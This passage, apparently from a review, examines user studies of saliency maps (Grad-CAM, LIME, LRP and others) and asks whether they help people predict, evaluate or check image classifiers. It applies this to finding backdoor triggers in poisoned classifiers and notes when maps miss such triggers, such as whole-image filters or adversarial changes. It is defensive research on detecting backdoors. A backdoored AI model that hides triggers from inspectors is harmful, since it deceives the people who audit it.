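Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP, a 2021 network that matches pictures with text. With every method, its average confidence in the right option was at most 21%. Newer models might do much better, which would make this kind of test far cheaper to run.

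### Predicting a classifier's answers

If a map helps someone understand a classifier, it should help them predict what the classifier will do with a new image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos, and earned £0.50 for every correct prediction.

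To help them, the researchers showed 12 similar training photos for each test photo. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants also saw maps of the 12 training photos, but not of the test photo. The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

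Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1% of the time (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Someone who always predicted that the network would report the animal would have been right on ten of the 14 photos, which is better than either group did, though participants couldn't have known this. Showing the network's scores for each class made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores affected how confident people felt.

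The maps may have helped most on the network's mistakes, which is where an inspector needs help. Alqaraawi and colleagues give two sets of figures for these mistakes. In their results, participants were right on 46.9% of the photos in which the network wrongly reported an animal and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. In their conclusion, the figures are 49.2% and 43.8%. The second set fits the 60.7% average almost exactly, so it probably describes only the people with maps. In that case, people without maps were right on about 45% of the false reports and 30% of the misses, and nearly all of the benefit came from the network's mistakes. Even with maps, people did worse on these mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

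The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. The researchers asked participants which features the network responded to, and sorted the answers into features that a map can point to, such as legs or ears, and general properties, such as colour or lighting. Features that a map can point to made up 84% of the answers from people with maps and 55% from people without them. This shift should help people find a patch trigger, which has a location in the image, but it could make a photo filter harder to find, because the inspector would need to think about colour and contrast.

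### Judging how good a classifier is

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 people, mostly graduates in information technology. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photos with their saliency maps. They then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six other photos it would classify correctly.

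| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks, and better than guided backpropagation at estimating accuracy. The differences are small, and no group saw only the photos, so it is unclear whether any of the maps helped. For locating triggers, however, LIME's boxes contained the cause of the error more often than Grad-CAM's did. People may find a coarse blob easier to interpret than a patchwork of segments, even when the segments fit the trigger better.

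Participants trusted the three kinds of map about equally and were similarly satisfied with them, averaging around 3.9 on a five-point scale. After a short introduction, 96% said they had a good understanding of how to use maps to evaluate a classifier, but they then got more than a third of their predictions wrong. An inspector's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the maps are working.

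Kares and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, Grad-CAM helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not those of two others.

### Checking single answers

Someone who suspects that an image contains a trigger has to decide whether to believe the classifier's answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied this decision with 320 members of the public. Participants saw a photo, the network's answer and its confidence, and said whether the answer was right. Most groups also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

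One of the heatmaps was a control. It came from a separate network that marks the most prominent object in a photo without using the classifier. Like the edge detector in the test by Casper and colleagues, it shows how much a heatmap can help without explaining anything about the model.

A third of the photos were *adversarial images*, in which the researchers had made tiny pixel changes that caused the network to give a wrong answer. Another third were ordinary photos that the network got wrong, and the rest were ordinary photos that it got right. The table shows the average accuracy across all three kinds.

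| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet photos | Dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet photos, the saliency maps made almost no difference, and people did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with the model's confidence alone. These scores are less impressive than they look, because someone who rejected every answer would have been right about 67% of the time.

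The maps did better on ordinary ImageNet photos in realistic proportions. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected the network's answers by confidence alone was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the answer and its confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and the best group with a heatmap reached 88.8%, a gain of four percentage points. But people shown the heatmap that did not depend on the classifier also beat the automatic rule, by at least about six points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the main object, which would not help an inspector find a trigger in the corner.

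Adversarial images are the closest match to triggered images, because an attacker causes the wrong answer in both. On adversarial photos of dogs, people tended to accept wrong answers more often when they saw a map or similar images than when they saw only the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the heatmaps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without showing any distinguishing feature. People might do better with maps of triggered images, because a trigger patch is visible and the adversarial changes were nearly invisible. But if a map misses the patch and marks the main object, people could still be led to accept the wrong answer.

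Similar training images could reveal a lot about a poisoned classifier. If the classifier labels a photo of a harvester with a yellow square as "tench", the most similar training images labelled "tench" might well be other photos with yellow squares. However, finding them requires the training data, which an inspector often doesn't have.

Experts didn't do much better than the public. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 77% of the time. The groups are too small to compare the methods reliably, but the results don't suggest that experience makes saliency maps much more useful.

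### Do automatic scores predict what helps people?

Sun and colleagues chose RISE for their user study because it had beaten other methods on automatic tests. That choice makes sense only if methods that score well on such tests also help people more, and the evidence for that is poor.

Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on each photo with three scores, including the pointing game, for how well the photo's saliency map matched a box around the object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For extremal perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dog photos, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 would explain only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. The comparison covered only photos that the network had classified correctly, so the scores might be more informative for photos it misclassified.

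Kares and colleagues tested seven scores for saliency maps, including the insertion and deletion measures that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven, but people estimated accuracy better with Grad-CAM. For each method, the researchers also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Of the 21 associations, 12 were statistically significant, and in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.

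These associations are uncertain because they rest on only 12 classes. The analysis also allowed for differences between participants but not for the possibility that some classes are harder to judge than others. The associations still make it risky to pick a method for human inspectors by its scores alone, though they don't show that good scores make maps less useful.

### When maps are likely to help

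To check whether a model relies on a suspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the cue and making maps for the class that the cue favours. For a poisoned classifier, this means a triggered image and the target class. The advice applies only to visible cues. When the researchers followed it, the maps' similarity to an ideal map was between 0.47 and 0.88 for a hospital tag, but only between 0.13 and 0.35 for a blurred background. Triggers that blur or recolour a whole photo would probably cause the same difficulty.

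In an experiment that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, the developers of LIME deliberately trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow behind the wolves. Participants first saw ten of its predictions and said whether they trusted the model. They then saw explanations of the same predictions, and their trust fell, as it should have. Snow is easy to see, and anyone can tell that it isn't part of a wolf. But the same people gave both answers, so some may have become suspicious just from looking at the photos a second time.

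People also need to know what a sensible map would look like. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps made better decisions than the automatic rule on ordinary ImageNet photos, but worse ones on ordinary photos of dogs. The researchers suggest that most people recognise everyday objects but can't tell similar breeds apart. Most people should recognise a coloured sticker on a road sign, but a trigger in a medical scan could look normal to anyone but a radiologist.

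A viewer who notices the right spot may still be wrong about what it means, so the guess needs testing. SentiNet does this by pasting the highlighted region onto other photos. The people in these studies could only look at the maps and give an opinion.
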